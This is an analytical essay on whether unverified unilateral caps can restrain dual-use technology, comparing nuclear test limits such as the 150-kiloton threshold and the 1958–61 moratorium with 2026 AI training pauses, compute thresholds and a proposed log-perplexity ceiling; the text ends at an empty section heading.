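# Can unverified unilateral caps on testing or compute restrain a dual-use technology?

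## What an unverified unilateral cap is

An unverified unilateral cap is a limit that a state or company sets on its own work on a dangerous technology, without anyone else being allowed to inspect whether it keeps to the limit. In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union each announced that their underground nuclear tests would not exceed 150 kilotons. That declared limit stood until 1990 under a treaty that neither country had ratified. In 2026 two American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, held back some of their own training runs, and OpenAI proposed a ceiling for the whole industry.

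A cap is a ceiling on a measured quantity, such as the energy of a test explosion, the range of a missile or the computing used to train an AI model. A moratorium is a declared halt, which amounts to a cap of zero. A cap is unilateral when one party adopts it on its own authority, whether or not it invites others to match it. It is unverified when no inspector visits and the parties exchange no agreed data. Outsiders may still learn something through remote monitoring, which means watching another party with one's own seismometers, satellites or intelligence, without its cooperation. For example, a large underground explosion registers on seismometers thousands of kilometres away.

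Dual-use technology has both civilian and military, or otherwise dangerous, uses. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) compares the most capable AI models to a jet engine, which can go into both civilian and military machines. Nuclear explosions were dual-use in a stricter sense, because the same blast that digs a canal can also test a warhead. In the 1970s, engineers in the United States and the Soviet Union hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and free natural gas. The two governments therefore negotiated a companion treaty on "peaceful" explosions, and the White House waited until it was ready before sending the weapons-test treaty to the Senate, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. A cap on only the military use can be evaded through the civilian use, but extending the cap to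 both deprives civilians of some benefits.

### Who promises, and who can look

Caps differ in how far the promise is shared. One party may limit only itself, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model. Rivals may also each announce a limit that they remain free to drop. Signatories to an unratified treaty have gone further by agreeing on a common text, but until ratification they owe little more than a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

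The 150-kiloton limit was closer to a treaty than to a unilateral cap. American and Soviet negotiators agreed on the number in Moscow in 1974, and when ratification stalled, the two governments separately announced that they would observe it. The limit is therefore good evidence of what happens without inspection, but much weaker evidence of what one party achieves by limiting itself alone, because each side knew the number the other had accepted.

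Caps also differ in how much an outsider can observe, ranging from nothing to remote monitoring to on-site inspection. The nuclear limit moved along this scale. According to FAS, the 1974 protocol called for each side to share the boundaries and geology of its test sites, the coordinates of each test afterwards, and the yields of a few explosions for calibration. The geology matters because the same explosion produces a different seismic signal depending on the rock's density and water content. That protocol never took effect, and negotiators replaced it in June 1990. In the meantime, each side relied mainly on its own instruments.

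Shortly before ratification, the two countries ran joint experiments that let each side's experts assess the other's methods of measuring yield, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017). From December 1990, the treaty allowed on-site inspection of any test planned above 35 kilotons. For tests planned above 50 kilotons, it also allowed hydrodynamic measurement, which calculates yield from the speed of the shock wave through the nearby ground.

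AI training is closer to the invisible end. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use and heat can reveal a large data centre, but power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing. A yield limit is also harder to check than a moratorium, because any detected explosion breaches a moratorium, but an observer checking a yield limit must also measure the explosion.

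### Why these quantities are easy to state

Yield is the energy released by a nuclear explosion, measured in tons or kilotons (thousands of tons) of TNT. The 150-kiloton limit is roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The largest weapon ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded about 50,000 kilotons, more than 300 times that later limit. A single yield limit can apply to every warhead design, and a government can promise to stay below it without revealing how its weapons work.

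Keeping every test below the 150-kiloton limit is harder, because designers cannot predict a yield precisely. The two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either could ask for consultations about them. So even with a negotiated limit stated as a single number, an observer who measured a test slightly above 150 kilotons could not conclude from that alone that the other side had cheated.

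Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. To a first approximation it is a product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. If the chips achieved a third of that over 95 days, the total was about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Transformer equates 10^27 FLOP with running a standard laptop for 30 million years, so 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to running one for 300,000 years.

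Ansari gives three reasons why regulators target compute before data or algorithms. Training needs large physical installations, so outsiders have some chance of detecting it. Governments can deny people access to the chips. And computing operations can be counted.

A count of operations, however, does not measure how efficiently the developer used them. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the training methods. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the operations, a run of 10^26 FLOP using it has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26. Effective compute measures progress better than a raw count, but it is harder for outsiders to calculate because they would need to know the developer's methods.

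OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 uses another quantity, log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text or code held out from its training. The model reads the held-out material one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average penalty for the probability it gave to the token that did come next:

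log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p over all N tokens

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and a lower score is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* lists the company's scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent milestone. If the scores use natural logarithms, the average uncertainty fell from the equivalent of choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens to choosing among 2.1.

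OpenAI computes its log-perplexity scores on its own internal code, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot check them. The scores look as precise as nuclear yields, but yields are measured in kilotons, a unit that is the same in Nevada and Kazakhstan.

### Caps and legal thresholds

The best-known compute thresholds in AI law, 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in California, trigger legal duties for developers that cross them. They are not caps, because those developers may continue training.

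Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can amend the threshold. These duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for many other AI systems but left these in place (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover. Such a restriction can keep a model off the European market,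 but training a model with more than 10^25 operations is not in itself an offence.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes its requirements. A developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures, which leaves the framework's content to the developer. New York and Illinois use the same 10^26 figure, and Illinois also requires annual independent audits, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency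 And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

Thresholds are not caps, but a developer might stay below one to avoid the duties it triggers, and for that developer the threshold would work much like a cap. A fixed threshold also imposes duties on more models as the field grows. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 FLOP, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A cap fixed at 10^26 FLOP would forbid more models every year, so the pressure to raise or abandon it would grow.

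Thresholds and caps also share a measurement problem. In April 2026 Ansari found that the European, American and British arrangements all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. The Commission's enforcement powers and the Illinois audits, which came later, give someone a right to ask for the records, but neither is a tested method for counting the operations of a developer that wants to hide them.

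### What a cap can do when its owner keeps it

A cap that a party keeps faithfully may stop a weapon or model from being developed, or slow its development so that it arrives later or in a lesser form. The cap may also displace the work to a route, time or place it does not cover, or change nothing because the party would have stayed below the ceiling anyway. Only stopping and slowing count as restraint. A single cap can have several of these effects at once, for instance by stopping one kind of test and displacing the effort into another.

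In AI, a cap on training compute could displace compute from training to use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 operations of training if the model answers in a single pass, but might need only 10^24 if the model samples many answers or reasons for longer in use. A developer under a cap of 10^25 could then have the capability without breaking its promise.

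Each of these results is a comparison with what would have happened without the cap, which can differ greatly from a comparison of before and after, as OpenAI's history shows. GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, used less compute in pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) than the model before it, though nobody had imposed a limit. Transformer, drawing on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, attributes the drop to a shortage of chips and to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance. If OpenAI had declared in February 2025 that it would not exceed the pretraining compute of its latest model before the autumn, it would have kept its word without changing what it did.

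A technology can advance quickly under a cap and still advance more slowly than it would have otherwise, so rapid progress doesn't show that the cap failed. The useful evidence is what the party was planning before it set the limit, such as the tests it had scheduled, the designs its engineers wanted to try, and the chips it had already bought. In the nuclear case, the two countries carried out many tests above 150 kilotons during the 1960s, but that alone does not show how many more they wanted to carry out after 1976.

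The result of the comparison also depends on whose progress it covers. A cap may slow the party that keeps it while rivals keep developing the technology at the same pace, or even faster if they gain customers and staff because of the cap.

### The cases

Governments, a research agency and companies have tried such limits since 1958, with the most recent coming from AI companies. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* described a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training, with the company's largest planned run on hold. OpenAI later said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported that Anthropic moved the start of its next training run from November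 to January while continuing smaller research projects. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted that OpenAI's proposed industry ceiling has no agreed milestone for lifting it and no one to verify it.

| Party | Quantity and limit | Dates | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, Soviet Union | Nuclear test explosions: none | 1958–1961 | Rivals, with seismometers and air samples |
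| United States, Britain, Soviet Union | Production of fissile material (the explosive material of nuclear weapons): announced cuts | 1964 | Rivals, through intelligence |
| United States, Soviet Union | Yield of underground tests: 150 kilotons | 1976–1990 | Rivals, with seismometers |
| US National Institutes of Health, for research it funded | Volume of certain cultures of genetically altered organisms: 10 litres | From 1976 | The laboratories' own institutions |
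| Iran | Range of ballistic missiles: 2,000 kilometres | Publicly declared by 2017 | Other states, by watching flight tests |
| OpenAI | Some training of its most capable models: none | 2026 | Chiefly the company itself |
| Anthropic | Start of its next large training run: not before January | From November 2026 | Chiefly the company itself |
| OpenAI, as a proposal to all developers | Log-perplexity: no figure agreed | Proposed November 2026 | Nobody yet named |

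## The case that a cap restrains without inspection

People who expect an uninspected cap to work argue first that a stopped weapons programme is hard to restart. When a government halts testing for several years, test crews tend to find other jobs, the budget tends to go elsewhere, and officials who want to resume tend to have fewer allies. In his 1960s essay *Unilateral Initiatives*, Horowitz warned that American arms workers would resist any move to wind down the race that employed them. Such resistance makes a cap hard to adopt, but it also suggests why one might last, since a smaller workforce makes a smaller lobby. The argument fits a moratorium much better than a ceiling, because crews who are still allowed to test at 150 kilotons keep their jobs.

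Supporters also argue that rivals can usually detect violations large enough to matter from outside, even if small ones may go unnoticed. In *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the research organisation CNA, McDonnell (2023) compared three American attempts at nuclear cooperation with the Soviet Union in the 1950s and 1960s. Cooperation was more likely to last when cheating was hard to conceal, when leaders looked years ahead, and when neither side worried about the other gaining more. The finding about cheating supports this argument, though it rests on only three cases.

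The remaining claims are about how a rival reacts to a cap. A country that caps its own testing or compute gives up something useful, so a rival has more reason to believe it than if it had only made a speech. The rival may also want to stop. If two countries each spend heavily on weapons that cancel each other out, both save money when both hold back, even if they remain enemies.

### Schelling's tacit bargain

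The economist Thomas Schelling developed this reasoning while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were observing a halt in nuclear testing. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) pointed out that the halt had no signed agreement and no inspectors. He thought both sides were probably observing it anyway, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise. Each side knew that the other was also forgoing tests and would probably respond to a test by resuming its own. Schelling considered that expectation the main sanction behind any arms agreement, signed or unsigned, so he counted the moratorium as real arms control.

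The two governments bargain through their conduct. One stops an activity in a way that its rival can recognise, and makes it known that the restraint will continue only while the rival does something comparable. It then watches the rival and either maintains the restraint or resumes the activity. Neither side has to trust the other, and Schelling suspected that pretending to trust would get in the way. The superpowers already behaved like this in other matters. Their patrolling bombers stayed on their own side of certain lines, and neither side jammed the other's military communications.

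Some restraint is worthwhile even if no other country reciprocates. Jervis quotes Schelling and Morton Halperin's remark that almost every objective of arms control is also an objective of a country's own military plans. For example, a country whose missiles can survive a surprise attack has less need to fire them on a false alarm. That makes the country safer whatever its rival does, and safer still if the rival builds the same kind of force.

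Schelling added that rivals who communicate mainly through their actions need simple limits, preferably all-or-none ones. A halt to all testing is easy to recognise, but he thought that if each side chose its own permitted yields, altitudes and locations, they would be unlikely to settle on the same or equivalent limits. By this reasoning, the 150-kiloton ceiling was a poor candidate for a tacit bargain, and the two governments did need negotiators to reach it. A log-perplexity ceiling is a worse candidate, because no score is an obvious place to stop.

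In Schelling's account, secrecy can also lead a government to build more missiles than it needs. Suppose a government feels safe as long as its enemy has no more than twice as many missiles. If it knows the enemy's total, it can stop building at a modest level, but if it has to guess, it may keep building to be sure. Schelling therefore wanted rivals to exchange some information even without a signed agreement. The test moratorium lasted about a year after his essay appeared. McDonnell recounts that it had held for nearly three years when Moscow resumed testing in September 1961.

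### Osgood's graduated steps

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, worried more that a rival would misread a concession. People tend to accept it when their own side sends troops near an enemy's border, but call it aggression when the enemy does the same. A rival who thinks this way will take a single concession for a trick. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), Osgood proposed a long series of small concessions, which he called GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction.

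Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, gives ten rules for the scheme. Put in order, they come to this:

1. Choose a concession small enough to leave the country able to retaliate against a nuclear attack and to meet a conventional one.
2. Announce it in advance as part of a policy of reducing tension, and invite the rival to respond in some form.
3. Carry it out on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
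4. If the rival responds in good faith, take a larger step. If not, keep taking steps of about the same risk for a considerable time, in different fields and places.

The invitation should leave the form of the response open, because specifying it exactly sounds like a demand. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a student newspaper's report, mentions withdrawing from some foreign bases as one possible first step. Osgood's rules do not include taking back a concession that goes unanswered. Matthew Bunn emphasizes reversibility more in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), arguing that if the rival does nothing, the government can undo its steps without much harm to its security.

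Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, distinguish GRIT from two similar strategies. Under GRIT, a government might remove 50 warheads from its missiles, say that more removals will follow, and invite the other side to take similar steps. Under tit-for-tat, it would remove 50, tell the press, and remove more only if the rival did the same. Under conditional reciprocity, it would offer to remove 100 if the rival removed 100 or the equivalent. A ceiling that stays fixed for years is not GRIT, because after the first day it gives the rival no new step to reciprocate.

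Osgood's GRIT scheme gives less support to unverified caps than its reputation suggests. One of its ten rules is that steps should be as unambiguous and as open to verification as possible. A halt to atmospheric tests meets that standard, but a company's promise about scores on its own internal code does not. The scheme is also meant to lower tension, and its rule about keeping the power to retaliate rules out deep cuts, so GRIT could succeed completely while weapons development continued at much the same speed.

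Another difficulty is that a rival who behaves well over small concessions may not do so when the stakes rise, because the temptation to exploit the other side also rises. Bidgood's *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021) cites this objection from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler.

### Kennedy's steps in 1963

On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and would not resume unless another country did. Five days later, by Osgood's account, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev welcomed the move and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days of the speech and completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty within about six weeks, according to Russia Matters. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere but left underground testing legal.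 In the following months, without negotiating the details, each side announced cuts in military spending and fissile material production, and modest troop withdrawals in Central Europe.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated this sequence as a test of the theory in a 1967 article, "The Kennedy Experiment". If Osgood was right, small and largely symbolic steps should have drawn responses of similar size, and they did. Etzioni's account, which the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes at length, adds that the dangers critics had warned of did not occur. The Soviet Union began to offer initiatives of its own, and Washington had to match them or spoil the improved mood. By the autumn the administration was slowing down because West Germany was objecting, an election year was approaching, and officials thought public hopes had run too high. Etzioni attributes the end of the experiment to American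 politics rather than Soviet cheating. Matthew Bunn thinks Etzioni ended his account too early, because reciprocal steps continued under President Johnson.

The obvious rival explanation is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both governments eight months before the speech. The New York Review of Books (1970) took this view, describing the thaw as the upswing after Cuba in a recurring cycle and the treaty as the outstanding example of a "theater of delusion". Having just come close to nuclear war, leaders might have negotiated a test ban even if Kennedy had not stopped testing first.

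Kennedy's move was also less unilateral than it looked. American University's *Norman Cousins JFK's Historic Peace Speech* recounts that Cousins, an American editor, met Khrushchev in April 1963 and reported back that Khrushchev was frustrated by Kennedy's tepid response. Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a speech about ending the Cold War and supplied a draft. So Kennedy had some reason to expect a good reception. Bunn and Holloway also found that in most cases where restraint drew a response, the two sides had talked beforehand.

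Kennedy may not have been trying out Osgood's idea. Matthew Bunn writes that Kennedy knew the book, and Bidgood found it listed in the guide to Kennedy's papers. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The steps could have worked without a plan, but 1963 is one episode with several plausible causes. It is best read fairly narrowly, as evidence that an uninspected halt can help two governments reach an agreement quickly when both already want one.

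### The argument applied to AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects a company's restraint to spread through competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top" in which a developer shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, which leads AI companies to compete on safety. A rival would then copy the careful company to protect its business, whereas Khrushchev was responding to an adversary. This mechanism suits a cap less well than it suits safety practices that customers value, because customers may prefer the more capable model.

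Amodei's plan reflects that difference. In September 2026, Anthropic committed alone to one step, giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. The next step is to limit the rate of progress, which requires companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with government support where the law makes that difficult. A further step would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic later postponed its next training run, which went beyond what the plan asked of one company acting alone.

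Others propose that the United States limit all its own developers without waiting for China. The fullest version is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options.

| Option | What it would limit | Suggested figure |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Any improvement in the most capable models, including unreleased ones | For example, 100% of compute spent running existing models for outside customers |
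| Compute floors | Compute left over for making models more capable | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% |
| Older models only | Which models may carry out or assist AI research | Models that finished training at least 9 months earlier |
| Risk ceiling | The risk of existential catastrophe, as outside assessors estimate it | For example, below 1% a month for each company |

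The group regards the pause as a stopgap. It proposes that the government then choose between the compute floors and the rule about older models, and move to a risk ceiling once competent assessors exist. The 5% figure is less strict than it looks, because some safety research also makes models more capable. In its projection, the group assumes that this spillover is equivalent to another 5% of compute.

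Auditors with extensive access would check that American companies complied, but between the United States and China these limits would be unilateral and unverified.

The group thinks the United States can risk this because it is ahead. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers get much of their progress from American work. They use algorithms discovered in the United States and rely on distillation, training their models on the outputs of stronger ones, so they would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. A cap could therefore slow a rival that had no wish to cooperate, which neither Schelling's bargain nor Osgood's scheme could do.

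The group adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a determined state, so racing ahead might hand China the results soon after. If Chinese dominance became imminent, the United States could speed up again. China might also adopt similar rules because it wants safe development too. The United States would tighten its policy if China regulated and loosen it if China accelerated, which is close to tit-for-tat. Even so, the group expects pacing by the United States alone to gain at most a year or so, and thinks an international agreement could gain years or decades.

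The Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes a more conditional proposal in a report of August 2026. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute into applying existing models or into safety work. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. The institute also proposes trying to lengthen the American lead through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and measures against distillation. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign computing without the other country's cooperation. The institute also says policies should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries, which any one-sided cap risks doing.

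### Premises that evidence can test

The nuclear and AI versions of the argument share four premises. First, the dangerous work must require the capped quantity. The cap stops little if designers can perfect a warhead with smaller explosions, or if developers can reach the same capability with less training compute. Second, outsiders must be able to notice any violation worth committing. Third, rivals must slow their own work in response to the cap, or depend on the leader so heavily that they slow down with it. Fourth, the promise must last long enough to change what anyone builds, despite changes of government in the nuclear case and rivals' new models in the AI case.

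## The case that a cap only displaces the work

A party can obey a cap and still build much the same weapons or models if the work does not really need the capped quantity. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, some advocates of a comprehensive nuclear test ban thought the 150-kiloton limit was "so high as to be meaningless". They also feared that it would delay a full ban, because governments would find it hard to abandon a threshold once it was in a treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, which opposed the limit in order to allow more high-yield tests, also recorded the complaint that 150 kilotons was much too high.

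The negotiating history gives these critics some support. Edward Ifft, deputy to the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that large tests in Nevada were already shaking buildings in Las Vegas, and that multi-megaton tests no longer seemed necessary. Both governments wanted an agreement in time for the 1974 summit, and a high threshold let them reach one quickly because it avoided arguments over verification and left room for plenty of testing.

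The fear of delay also had a precedent. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended atmospheric tests, which calmed the public's fear of fallout and weakened the pressure for a full ban. According to the National Academies, the two governments did not make another serious effort for 14 years. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had backed the treaty only after the administration promised a comprehensive programme of underground tests and continued support for the weapons laboratories. Getting the treaty through the Senate therefore depended partly on letting testing move underground.

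### Four kinds of displacement

The work can move to another time, method, place or category.

- In time: the party does the work before the cap begins or after it ends. The Soviet Union completed a major test series shortly before it offered to stop testing in early 1958.
- In method: the party gets the same result by a technique that the cap leaves alone. A weapons laboratory replaces a test explosion with a computer simulation.
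- In place: another country or company does the work. An AI researcher moves to a country without restrictions.
- In category: the party relabels the work as something exempt. A government tests a warhead design in an explosion that it says is for digging a canal.

Negotiators can prevent some relabelling. Ifft explains that, under the companion treaty on peaceful explosions, any explosion inside a declared weapons test site counted as a weapons test and any elsewhere counted as peaceful. Each individual explosion had to stay below 150 kilotons either way, so a party gained nothing by mislabelling one. A party that caps only itself has no negotiating partner to insist on such a rule, and it decides for itself what counts.

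A developer can make up part of the time it loses to a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* distinguishes a developer that resumes its old rate of progress after a pause from one that catches up to where it would have been. A model by the economist Li Gan helps to separate the two (Gan 2026, in *Agreements Have a Clock*). In its illustrative version, a developer's compute doubles every six months, even during a pause, and quadrupling the compute used for research doubles the pace of research. One stretch of AI development takes 18 months without a pause. If the developer pauses for 12 months before starting, the chips it has accumulated let it cover the same stretch in about 11 months. It therefore finishes after about 23 months, only about five months late. If it had also stopped adding chips during the pause, it would have finished the full 12 months late.

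The nuclear testing moratorium ended with a similar rush in 1961, when the Soviet Union carried out 30 atmospheric tests within 60 days, with a greater total yield than all previous tests combined. That pace suggests that Soviet designers had kept working during the halt.

A country or company that takes over capped work tends to replace only part of it if it had relied on the one that stopped, as Chinese AI developers rely on American ones. In Gan's model, fitted to the AI Futures Project's estimate of catch-up time, such a follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. A rival may also suspect that the work has moved elsewhere, whether or not it has. When France began testing nuclear weapons in February 1960, the Soviet government called the French tests a cover for Western testing.

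### Compute as a proxy for capability

Sceptics of compute limits make a similar argument about method. The computer scientist Sara Hooker made it just after the European Union and the United States adopted compute thresholds. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the link between training compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, because developers can substitute other things for training compute. They can clean their data, train a model further on examples of instructions being followed, or let it use more compute when it answers. Hooker was criticising legal thresholds, but the argument also applies to caps.

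Hooker's evidence was that small models had begun to beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. But parameters are an imperfect guide to compute, since a small model trained on much more text may use as many operations as a large one. Hooker also expected developers to exploit vague rules about which operations count, and cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hooker proposed a threshold that moves automatically with the models released each year, alongside an index of several other measures. A later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, extends the argument.

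Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5, which used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, was a later exception. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defended thresholds as one tool among many and called effective compute a highly promising alternative.

Hooker and the defenders of thresholds can both be right, because they compare models over different periods. In any one year, the best models tend to be among those that used the most compute, so a threshold can help a regulator find that year's riskiest models. But the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over several years, which weakens a cap that is meant to last.

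OpenAI's proposed ceiling on log-perplexity partly addresses this problem. Better data and algorithms lower a model's score just as more compute does, so a developer cannot avoid the ceiling by training more efficiently. But the score covers only pretraining. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. A ceiling at GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI's own post lists this weakness and proposes limits based on perplexity "and other measurements".

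### A model of a compute cap

A simple calculation with effective compute, the product of training compute and efficiency, shows how much progress better methods could preserve under a cap.

Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold. If a cap freezes training compute and efficiency keeps improving as before, effective compute still grows threefold. The fair comparison is on a logarithmic scale, on the assumption that each multiplication of effective compute by the same factor improves a model by about the same amount:

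log 3 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.44

The developer therefore advances at about 44% of its former rate. After two years it has gained a factor of 9 instead of 144, and it needs about four and a half years to reach 144. These growth rates are only illustrative. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of efficiency growth ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

The result changes if the cap itself affects how quickly efficiency improves.

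| Efficiency gains under the cap | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share of former rate | Time to gain a factor of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, for comparison | 12-fold | 100% | 1 year |
| Continue as before | 3-fold | 44% | 2.3 years |
| Run at half speed, because they partly need growing compute | 1.7-fold | 22% | 4.5 years |
| Stop, because they wholly need growing compute | None | 0% | Never |
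| Run at double speed, because freed chips and staff go into research | 9-fold | 88% | 1.1 years |

The case for slower efficiency gains is that researchers need compute to discover better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiments are the only input to this research. In the long run, their model gives:

growth rate of efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute

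Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the growth rate of all research compute halves, progress also halves. If the model includes human researchers, progress falls by about 45%. In the simpler calculation above, progress would fall by only 28% if compute growth halved from fourfold to twofold a year.

However, Whitfill and colleagues model a slowdown in all research compute, whereas a cap on the largest training run would not affect most experiments. They also assume that AI systems cannot keep speeding up research without more compute.

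Some efficiency gains also depend on the size of the final training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested old and new training methods on small models. Earlier research had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the improvements they tested at small scale together gave less than a tenfold gain. The largest gains came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It needed about an eighth of its predecessor's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level.

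A developer with frozen compute would miss the extra gains that come with scale but could still discover methods that work well at its existing scale. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the findings for large models are extrapolations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while a developer has enough training compute to exploit them. The 44% figure assumes the opposite, that a better algorithm gives the same gain on any compute budget, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calls scale-invariant progress.

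But a developer barred from running a larger training job could offset some of the slowdown by using the chips for many small experiments and assigning its engineers to finding better methods. If Gan's rule for research also held for efficiency, four times as much compute for experiments would double the pace of efficiency improvement, and the developer's overall progress would be only 12% slower than before the cap. The boost might not last, because the developer can move chips from training to experiments only once and ideas may get harder to find.

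AI systems that do research could sustain the boost for longer. Efficiency might then grow more than twelvefold a year, in which case a capped developer would advance faster than it did before the cap, though more slowly than if it could also run larger training jobs.

Even in the middle case, where efficiency triples every year, a fixed cap allows more effective compute over time. To hold effective compute steady, the cap would have to fall by a factor of three every year, from 10^26 operations to about 10^24 after four years. But the pressure tends to be toward raising limits. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's legal threshold tenfold.

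### Limiting every input

Some researchers conclude that a halt must cover all the main inputs to AI progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists these as compute, algorithms and data, and argues that a halt needs both chip controls and research restrictions. Scher's proposal builds on a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would restrict research on more capable general models but allow work on narrow, safe models. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to delay AI for more than a few months.

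Limits on every input would leave fewer ways around a cap, but research would be much harder for outsiders to observe than a large data centre. Scher cites a study of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them had required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher considers a cluster that small effectively undetectable. Checking whether an idea works at scale takes much more compute, so the other half would be easier to notice. It also helps that few people can do this research, perhaps tens of thousands, though this helps less as AI systems take over the work.

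Scher's answer is verification, with 28 candidate methods including whistleblowers, resident auditors and reviews of training code. A company or country acting alone could adopt the same restrictions without verification, but others would then have to trust its account of thousands of small experiments. The argument therefore counts against a unilateral cap on compute and provides little support for a broader one.

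### What a detour costs

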